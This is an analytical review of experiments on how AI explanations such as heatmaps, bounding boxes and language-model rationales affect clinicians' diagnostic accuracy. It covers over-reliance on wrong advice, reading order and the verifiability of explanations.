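The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the history, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model provided the estimates for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model provided them for the other three. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heatmap beside each AI estimate.

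Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model's estimates raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased models' estimates lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. Heatmaps seemed to recover about two points of that loss, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have added about a quarter to the harm or undone nearly two-thirds of it. Even with heatmaps, clinicians were clearly less accurate with a biased model than with no AI.

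This result is more discouraging than the chest X-ray data from Chapagai and colleagues, in which ordinary false alarms seldom came with a misplaced heatmap. Here the warning was visible, because the heatmap for patients over 80 highlighted areas of low bone density, which is unrelated to pneumonia.

According to Jabbour, clinicians missed the warning because they had to understand both the heatmap and what it implied. With the age-biased model, a clinician first has to notice that the heat lies on bone. On a frontal chest X-ray the ribs overlap the lungs, so heat on a rib can look like heat on the lung behind it. The clinician then has to recall that bones lose density with age, work out that the model is using age as a substitute for signs of infection, and decide how far to discount its estimate. The heatmap helps only with the first step. Old age also makes pneumonia more likely, so even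 a clinician who recognised the shortcut might have found the estimate reasonable.

Some clinicians may have barely looked at the heatmaps. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In addition, the participants in Jabbour's trial were not radiologists, and the X-ray was only one of several things they had to consider.

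### Boxes compared with similar cases

A box round an abnormality needs less interpretation than a heatmap. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports a study in *Radiology* in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared boxes (a "local" explanation) with similar images from earlier patients (a "global" one). In the experiment, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays. They looked at each X-ray first and then received advice from a simulated AI, along with one of the two kinds of explanation. The advice was right in three-quarters of the readings.

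When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. In the experiment's mix of right and wrong advice, these figures give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with similar cases. Even if the 2.5-point loss under wrong advice were real, boxes would give lower overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

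The researchers found no evidence that the type of explanation mattered when the advice was wrong, but they could have missed a sizeable effect. Physicians received wrong advice in about 440 readings. If half of those readings came with boxes and every reading were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The true interval is wider, because many physicians read the same few X-rays.

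Boxes also led physicians to accept or reject the advice faster. The researchers call this measure "simple trust" and describe it roughly as "reliance without verification". Boxes increased it even when the advice was wrong, and there was no significant difference in how long physicians spent on right and wrong advice. A busy department would welcome faster decisions if accuracy held up. But physicians who catch errors by checking should take longer over a box that doesn't fit the X-ray, and there was no sign of this.

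The experiment had no group that received the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so it cannot show whether a box is better than no explanation. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues made that comparison in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), using only correct advice. They gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, sometimes also marking the abnormality on the image. The marks raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

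The marks may help radiologists as well as non-radiologists. The two groups' gains are similar, and most of the X-rays were easy enough that radiologists had little room to improve. On the one X-ray that physicians often got wrong, the marks seem to have helped radiologists considerably too. However, all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance. The same marks might have been just as persuasive beside wrong diagnoses.

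### The neurosurgeons and the 31% figure

In their review, Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of neurosurgeons in which 31% of the changes of mind prompted by explanations were wrong. The original paper is less alarming. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade brain tumours (gliomas) on 25 MRI scans. They decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower grade. They answered for each scan first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a heatmap.

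The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and it brought them roughly level with the AI's own accuracy of 88%. The AI's answer led them to change 44 of 759 decisions, always to match the AI, and 36 of those changes were right. The heatmap led to only 13 changes, of which four (31%) were wrong. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 58%, so it does not clearly differ from the 18% of changes that were wrong after the AI's answer alone.

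The published counts show that in eight of the 13 changes, the neurosurgeon had still disagreed with the AI before seeing the heatmap and then switched to its answer. Six of those switches were right and two were wrong. In the other five, the neurosurgeon had agreed with the AI and then changed to a different answer, rightly in three cases and wrongly in two. Supporters of explanations hope for corrections like those three, where seeing the AI's reasons helps a doctor realise that both answers were wrong. But the neurosurgeon and the AI gave the same wrong answer 47 times, so the heatmap led to a correction in about one in 16 of those cases.

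The quality of the heatmap was probably not the main problem. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 methods and chosen SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of the image, because it reflected the model's decisions most accurately. The neurosurgeons complained that the map showed which areas influenced the AI's decision but not why. One saw part of a tumour highlighted and asked, "Was it central necrosis?" (dead tissue in the middle of the tumour). That seemed unlikely, because the map had left out a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere.

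A map's plausibility was also a poor guide to whether the AI was right. The neurosurgeons rated how well each map matched their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1. One map shown with a wrong answer scored 6.7, while another shown with a right answer scored 3.1. The AI was wrong on only three scans, which is too few to show much about its errors in general. Jin and colleagues also question the reference label of the scan whose map scored 6.7, so that error may have been a fault in the label.

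The order of the steps may have hidden some benefit of the heatmap. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw it, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the neurosurgeons may have anchored on those answers. A doctor who sees the heatmap earlier might use it more, which could help or harm their judgement.

### Faces, bones and skin

Medical geneticists often recognise rare syndromes from a patient's face. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, showed 31 geneticists photographs of 18 children, some with one of five syndromes and some with none. All 31 first answered without the AI. Then 18 saw the AI's probabilities, and the other 13 saw the same probabilities with a heatmap and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on 12 and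 wrong on six.

This study and those by Jabbour's and Jin's teams all compared AI answers alone with AI answers plus heatmaps, and all included wrong AI answers. The table shows how much accuracy changed from unaided reading, in percentage points. For the hospital clinicians, "right" and "wrong" refer to the standard and biased models. The neurosurgeons' figures come from the published counts.

| Participants | AI right, answer only | AI right, with heatmap | AI wrong, answer only | AI wrong, with heatmap |
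|---|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians | +2.9 | +4.4 | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| 35 neurosurgeons | +5.4 | +6.0 | −9.0 | −7.9 |
| 31 geneticists | +19.0 | +14.6 | −21.3 | −20.5 |

In all three studies, wrong AI answers reduced accuracy slightly less when shown with a heatmap, but the difference was only about one or two points. If heatmaps had no effect, all three results would still point in the same direction by chance one time in four. The table provides no evidence that an ordinary heatmap makes a wrong answer much more persuasive, and little evidence that it protects against one. The AI's answer itself had by far the largest effect on accuracy.

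Heatmaps did not improve the geneticists' accuracy, but their confidence changed in a helpful direction. It rose more with heatmaps than without them when the AI was right (0.41 points against 0.30, on a five-point scale) and fell more when the AI was wrong (0.15 against 0.06). These differences are small and uncertain, but if they are real, the heatmaps made some geneticists doubt a wrong answer without abandoning it. That doubt could still be useful in practice, because geneticists can order a test when they are unsure, and the experiment did not allow this.

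A heatmap can contain a clue that clinicians don't use. In one example, the child in the photograph had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave a probability of 89.5% to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team said that many clinicians may not know this. Accuracy on this photograph fell in both groups, and more so in the group with the heatmap.

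*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that seeing a heatmap without the AI's diagnosis made participants less accurate on abnormal X-rays. The study tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of the arm and hand, using an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants judged each examination first without AI, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis. On examinations with a fracture or other abnormality, their accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis. The fall was larger among students, who also reported changing their minds after a heatmap more often than qualified radiographers (23.5% against 14.3%).

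A heatmap alone doesn't show which answer it supports, which may be why it misled people. But the result comes from nine abnormal examinations, and participants' unaided accuracy across all the examinations was 52%, close to guessing. More than 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone. The study is a reason not to show a heatmap before the answer it explains, but it doesn't establish how radiographers would respond at a proper workstation.

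The results from dermatology are better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed explanations to resemble those a dermatologist would give. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* recounts that these explanations raised trust and confidence among the 116 clinicians who took part. In the follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 2.8 points higher when the AI gave explanations than when it did not. Eye-tracking showed that they looked more closely at an image when they disagreed with the AI.

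That gain is small, and not every dermatologist benefited, but it is consistent with the neurosurgeons' complaint. An explanation tailored to dermatology can give a doctor more to check than a location, which may be why it did better than a plain heatmap.

### Good ratings and small gains

The review by Ud Din and colleagues found a similar gap between what clinicians think of heatmaps and how much heatmaps help them. In one of the studies it covers, Karagoz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. The survey did not measure whether their diagnoses improved. Natali and colleagues (2023) measured the diagnostic accuracy of 16 orthopaedists and found that adding coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions did not improve it. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians progressively more detailed explanations of an AI's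 breast cancer assessments, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the AI's answer alone, and they found the detailed explanations harder to understand.

Clinicians' own reports are a weak substitute for such tests. In another study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often believed they understood an AI's output better than they did. People can also like a heatmap for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as how quickly it directs them to the relevant part of a scan.

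Some of the review's favourable counts need correcting. Its 23 studies with better diagnostic decisions include the neurosurgeon study, because of the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. The AI's answer accounts for 5.2 of those six points, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be chance. The review also says the facial study found high satisfaction with saliency explanations, but Sümer and colleagues report an average usefulness of −0.44 for the heatmaps and −0.55 for the region scores on a scale from −2 to +2. More than a third of the ratings were the lowest possible. The geneticists did, however, rate the AI's probabilities positively.

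In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations have done better than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022), in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of saliency map. Those people were not medical experts, so their preferences are weak evidence of what would help a radiologist. The review also omits the experiments by Jabbour, Prinster, Gaube and their colleagues, which are among the largest with clinicians. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians who received correct advice did better with boxes than with similar cases. Whether examples help more than heatmaps or boxes may depend on the task, or on how much work it takes to use the examples.

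### What a better model would change

Several of these experiments tested systems that are now old. The radiographers took part in 2021, the neurosurgeons in 2021 and early 2022, and Jabbour's clinicians in 2022 and early 2023. A better model would change some of the results, but probably not all of them.

The net benefit of AI assistance depends heavily on the model's accuracy. When shown only the AI's probabilities, the geneticists gained 19.0 points when the AI was right and lost 21.3 when it was wrong. The overall gain was less than six points because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the AI was wrong a third of the time. If geneticists responded the same way to an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, they would gain about 17 points. The neurosurgeons' improvement depended on an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and the radiographers' results depended on one that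 was barely better than chance.

The responses to wrong advice have more to do with people than with the technology. Prinster's team used a simulated AI and Jabbour's used deliberately biased models, so better image recognition would not have changed what their participants saw. In Prinster's study, physicians accepted boxed advice faster even when it was wrong, and in Jabbour's, clinicians failed to act on heatmaps that showed a model's bad reasoning. Later studies have not settled whether better explanations would change this. The geneticists in the 2025 study responded to wrong answers in much the same way with or without heatmaps, but the radiologists in Pesapane's 2026 mammography experiment followed altered categories about half as often when they had heatmaps.

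A better network might produce heatmaps that highlight the right area more often, but the neurosurgeons would still have to work out what the highlighted tissue was and why it mattered.

As models improve, their remaining errors will probably be concentrated in subtle cases, where they may be harder to catch. On the nine photographs with obvious facial features, the geneticists' accuracy rose by about 14 points when they saw the AI's probabilities, with or without heatmaps. On the nine with subtle features, it fell by 2.3 points with the probabilities alone and by 8.3 points with heatmaps as well, though the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

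## Written explanations from language models

A written rationale can supply what the neurosurgeons found missing from a heatmap, because it names the signs and links them to a conclusion. If the stated reason for calling the mass in the opening example benign is its smooth margin, the radiologist can check the sign and the conclusion separately. The margin may not be smooth, or the conclusion may be wrong despite a smooth margin because the rationale omits the faint radiating lines.

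A rationale can also persuade when it should not, because a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, whereas a misplaced hot spot on a heatmap sometimes looks wrong. The text also may not describe how the AI reached its answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the image and the classifier's label to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, and told it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so replacing the classifier's weights with random values would not have affected the text as long as the label stayed the same. These rationales would therefore fail the test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to heatmaps.

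### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. They randomly assigned each person to see the AI's prediction with either a confidence figure, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or a written rationale. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's output and others saw it from the start.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. The table shows how much the lay people's accuracy changed with the AI, in percentage points.

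| Assistance | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the December 2025 preprint. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author gives the same figures for written rationales, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

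The heatmap hardly changed the effect of the prediction, as in most of the imaging experiments. The written rationale added 4.8 points to the gain when the AI was right and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong. Neither addition was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108), but the gap between the two situations widened significantly, from 23.2 points to 34.5 (p = 0.032). The evidence that rationales made people follow the AI more closely is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about the exact gain or loss is weaker.

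Three dermatologists rated the written explanations for correctness and for how well they supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about 11 points more from a written explanation than from a heatmap, and about 9 points more than from similar images.

The rationales often described doubtful features as clear, but seldom mentioned signs that were absent. In one case, the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay person who looks at an irregular mole after reading that sentence will probably agree. The set-up may have made such sentences especially convincing, because the participants had just read a tutorial on the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry, border and colour, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to use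 the same list.

The AI raised lay people's overall accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, with accuracy on harmless moles rising by 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing up to three possible diagnoses for each. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published paper, Zewe adds that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but there is little evidence for this or for Xu and colleagues' conclusion.

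Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would have been misled without any change in the score. The answer format also limited the harm of wrong advice, because physicians could add the AI's suggestion to their list and keep their own. With the AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but their list included the right diagnosis about 60% of the time. To find out whether physicians resisted wrong advice, the researchers would need to count how often physicians added the AI's wrong diagnosis to a list that did not already contain it.

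The advantage of the prediction alone is also uncertain. The prediction alone raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and written rationales raised it by 17.7, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268), with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the rationale. One result in the rationale's favour is that among physicians who received written rationales, the more confident ones tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08).

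Reading order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The estimated difference between AI-first and human-first reading was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians (interval −9 to +5). Reading order did seem to change the share of people whom Xu and colleagues call "deferential", meaning that they were right on some cases where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. When the AI came first, that share was 8.4 points higher among lay people, though not significantly so, and 19 points higher among physicians with written rationales. Columbia DBMI presents the physician result as a weak point in their resistance. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

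The label "deferential" is doubtful for this task. If the AI errs on two cases, a physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores it completely will still get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and will then usually count as deferential. Weaker diagnosticians are therefore more likely to be labelled deferential whatever they think of the AI, which affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate on their own. The same problem affects a comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and were more often deferential than the physicians. Experience may well protect physicians from deferring to the AI, but a task they usually get right unaided would test this much better.

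### A formula for persuasion

The 257 medical students studied by Khanna and colleagues, in their fourth to sixth years, started out more accurate, so their accuracy could fall further. They were right 61.7% of the time on a preliminary test. In the study, each student chose drugs for 15 patients described in writing, with five options per patient. GPT-4o supplied the advice and was right on 73.4% of the question bank. The students divided 100 points among the five drugs before and after the advice, and the researchers paid them more for putting points on the right one.

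The advice took four forms. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also read the AI's reasoning. The table gives the average final probability that students assigned to the correct drug.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Single recommendation, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
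| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two options with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Across both formats, explanations raised the figure from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when it was wrong. At the AI's actual accuracy, the net gain is 3.3 points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the same paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, which would reduce the net gain to about two points.

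Khanna and colleagues stress that explanations did more harm when the AI gave probabilities (6.6 points versus 3.1). They suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the percentages were meant to convey. That may be true, but when the advice was wrong, students who saw explained probabilities still did slightly better than students who saw a single recommendation with no explanation. Showing a second option probably helped, because it was sometimes the right one.

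To describe the effect of the text, the researchers add a term to the Bayesian benchmark. In odds form, their model is:

new odds = old odds × μ / [(1 − μ)/4] × exp(λq)

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, and 4 is the number of wrong drugs a mistaken AI could have chosen. q is the quality of the explanation as the student perceives it, from 0 to 1, and λ is the student's susceptibility to explanations. With no explanation, the last term is 1. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance and an AI that is 73% accurate recommends it. The recommendation multiplies the odds by 10.8, which raises the student's estimate to 82%. If the explanation is persuasive enough to double the resulting odds, the estimate rises to 90%.

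One assumption in the model is that explanations are on average equally good whether the AI is right or wrong. A student who treats good prose as a sign of accuracy will therefore overtrust every recommendation.

Running the benchmark backwards gives the AI accuracy that would justify each student's change of mind. (A move from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of about 77%, not the 85% in the paper's own illustration.) With explanations, students updated as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, already above the true 73%. The explanations therefore account for only about four points of the excess when the AI was right and three when it was wrong. These similar increases fit the assumption that right and wrong explanations are equally convincing.

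Bias explains only part of the 88.2%. A student who sees the right drug recommended may recognise it as right, which justifies more confidence than the AI's average record would. A fairer comparison averages over right and wrong advice, which gives about 86% with explanations and 82% without. Students still gave the AI too much credit by this measure, assuming their errors were independent of the AI's.

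Explanations did the most harm to students who had begun with the right answer. When the AI recommended a wrong drug, their final accuracy was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Much of the harm came from the recommendation itself, since accuracy fell steeply even without an explanation. When the AI was right, explanations helped students who had begun with a wrong answer by nearly as much, raising their final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Capable students who were unsure of themselves lost more from explained errors than they gained from explained correct advice.

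The model's more confident answers, about half of the total, were right 74.4% of the time, hardly more than the 73.4% for all its answers. One proposed remedy is to show explanations only when the AI is confident, but confidence figures like these could not have been used to decide which explanations to withhold.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In this randomised experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. Each case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

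Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The standard answer raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was significant. Step-by-step reasoning beat the standard answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040). After the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills, the gap was 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.081).

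The researchers' explanation is that visible reasoning helped radiologists to spot the model's mistakes. The figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support.

| Form of advice | AI accuracy | Radiologists who gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation shown with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning gave the AI's wrong diagnosis far less often than those shown the list, but about as often as those shown the standard answer. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, flawed reasoning did not make radiologists suspicious of it. They gave that diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the steps contained errors and 90.8% when they did not.

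A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right this way, compared with 15 for the standard answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. One more correct answer in 20 could raise the accuracy of a group that follows good advice by up to five percentage points. In the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three forms, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with it, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer. These percentages cover only eight of the 20 cases, and the high scores suggest the AI was right in them, so they are little evidence of how well radiologists catch its errors. In a regression that adjusted for the AI's correctness, step-by-step reasoning still did better than both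 alternatives.

The "standard answer" also often gave brief reasons. It averaged 63 words and the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189, so the experiment mainly compared a short rationale with a long one.

### Why the findings differ, and what stronger models change

Only some of these experiments isolate the effect of the written explanation. The lay people and the medical students saw advice of the same accuracy with and without a rationale, and in both groups the rationale helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The groups of radiologists received different diagnoses as well as different explanations, so part of the 12.2 points comes from the better diagnoses. The physicians' results look different mainly because the physicians could rarely diagnose the diseases.

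The source of the text may matter too. GPT-4V was justifying another system's label, whereas the radiologists read reasoning from the model that had made the diagnosis. That reasoning may still not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. In the example printed in the radiology paper, GPT-4 states its diagnosis in the first sentence and then lists the supporting findings, much as a model would if it had been given the answer.

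Adding a written rationale to the AI's prediction would usually improve average accuracy. If participants' responses stayed the same, the rationale would improve lay people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, and medical students' whenever it was right more than about 44% of the time. However, average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless appointment as equally bad.

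All three experiments used models that are now old. The skin experiments took place in 2024. The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the advice they received came from a version of GPT-4 released in February 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so a repeat of any of these experiments would probably contain many fewer wrong diagnoses.

Better models would probably reduce the total harm from explanations, judging by the figures in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. The researchers themselves expect the problem to get worse, because better models will explain right and wrong answers more convincingly. In the experiment, explanations lowered the probability students gave the correct drug by 4.9 points on the 27% of cases where the AI was wrong, or 1.3 points averaged over all cases. Suppose a newer model is wrong on 5% of cases and explains its errors so well that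 students give the correct drug no chance. Its explanations would reduce that probability by at most 14.3 points on those cases, or 0.7 points averaged over all cases. This assumes students would trust an unexplained recommendation no more than they did in the experiment, although people may check less when errors are rare.

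## When explanations help: order, expertise and the chance to check

A hospital can do little about how often a model is wrong, but it can decide when clinicians see the output, how long they have to consider it and what appears beside the answer. There is less evidence on these choices than on AI assistance in general, and some of the most useful experiments gave participants no explanation beyond a confidence figure.

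### Whether the clinician reads first

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output, and calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. Reading first keeps the AI's marks from directing the initial search. It also lets a department log each disagreement with the software and check later whether the reader or the software was right.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their findings first, then saw the output and could revise them. The output showed the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, with a red flag at 60% or more.

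The AI-first radiologists reported 71% of the flagged findings and the human-first radiologists 65%. Findings close to the cut-off show anchoring most clearly. A finding with a score of 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one with 58%, so radiologists should treat the two almost alike. Yet the AI-first group reported 20% of findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the human-first group. That group revised so few answers that most of its 15-point jump probably reflects differences between the findings. The AI-first group's jump was 13 points larger, which is a reasonable estimate of the flag's effect. Anchoring was weaker for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked at those more carefully.

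Reading the images before seeing the AI's advice seems to have reduced the influence of both right and wrong advice. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, when the AI was right, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time and the human-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time and the human-first group 66%. These differences are small compared with their uncertainty. But the human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which it and the AI disagreed. The AI alone was right on 94% of all findings and the human-first group on 90%, so the group must have passed over many useful corrections.

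Physicians in a 2026 trial were much more willing to change their minds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others first worked through the case with conventional resources, such as medical databases and web searches, before seeing it. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 85% with the AI as first opinion, 82% with the AI as second opinion and 75% with conventional resources alone.

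The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, so some of that group's gain could come from taking a second look. The two orders differed by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), which is not statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues also detected no effect of order on accuracy. But the AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

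Physicians who record a first reading can still change to a wrong answer. After the second opinion, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12 (8% of the total). Physicians can return to their recorded reading, but it doesn't show whether the AI's objection is correct. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists who had recorded a judgement followed altered categories almost as often as those who had not. The display may also matter. GPT-4 criticised each physician's own list of diagnoses, and the physicians had to revise or confirm their answers, whereas the veterinary radiologists could move on to the next image.

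The second opinion was also less independent than it looked, because the physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample from the AI-first group, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers. A physician who sees the same diagnoses come back may mistake repetition for independent confirmation. Software could avoid this by producing its analysis before it receives the physician's.

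Answering before seeing the AI's answer seems to add little time, though neither study is conclusive. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in either order. The physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the second-opinion group.

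### When checking is easier than solving

A clinician who disagrees with the AI still has to work out who is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze in which a person must decide whether any path leads to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws a path, the person can see in a few seconds whether the path crosses a wall.

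With an explanation like this, even a poor AI can help. Suppose a person solves 80% of problems alone and an AI solves 10%, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and solves 80% of the remaining problems, which gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. Fok and Weld use the term "complementary performance" for a result better than either the person or the AI could achieve alone.

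Heatmaps rarely allow this kind of check. They can expose a bad reason for an answer, but Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps. A wrong answer often has a plausible reason behind it, as the false alarms studied by Chapagai and colleagues did. An answer can also be right even though the reason for it is bad, and a clinician who then rejects it makes a new mistake or at least has to solve the case from scratch.

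Even in the maze, a drawn path can only confirm that a route exists. A path that crosses a wall doesn't rule out other routes, and if the AI answers "no", it has no path to draw. Radiologists face the same difficulty when software marks nothing on a mammogram.

A harder version of the maze has three exits, and the person must find the nearest. Drawing the path to one exit doesn't help much, because the person needs all three paths to compare their lengths. Many diagnoses are similar, because the doctor also has to weigh the evidence for the alternatives.

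To support the argument, Fok and Weld classified earlier experiments covering 29 tasks. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people performed as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. Only one of the 29 tasks, choosing treatment for sepsis, was medical, and its explanations did not allow verification.

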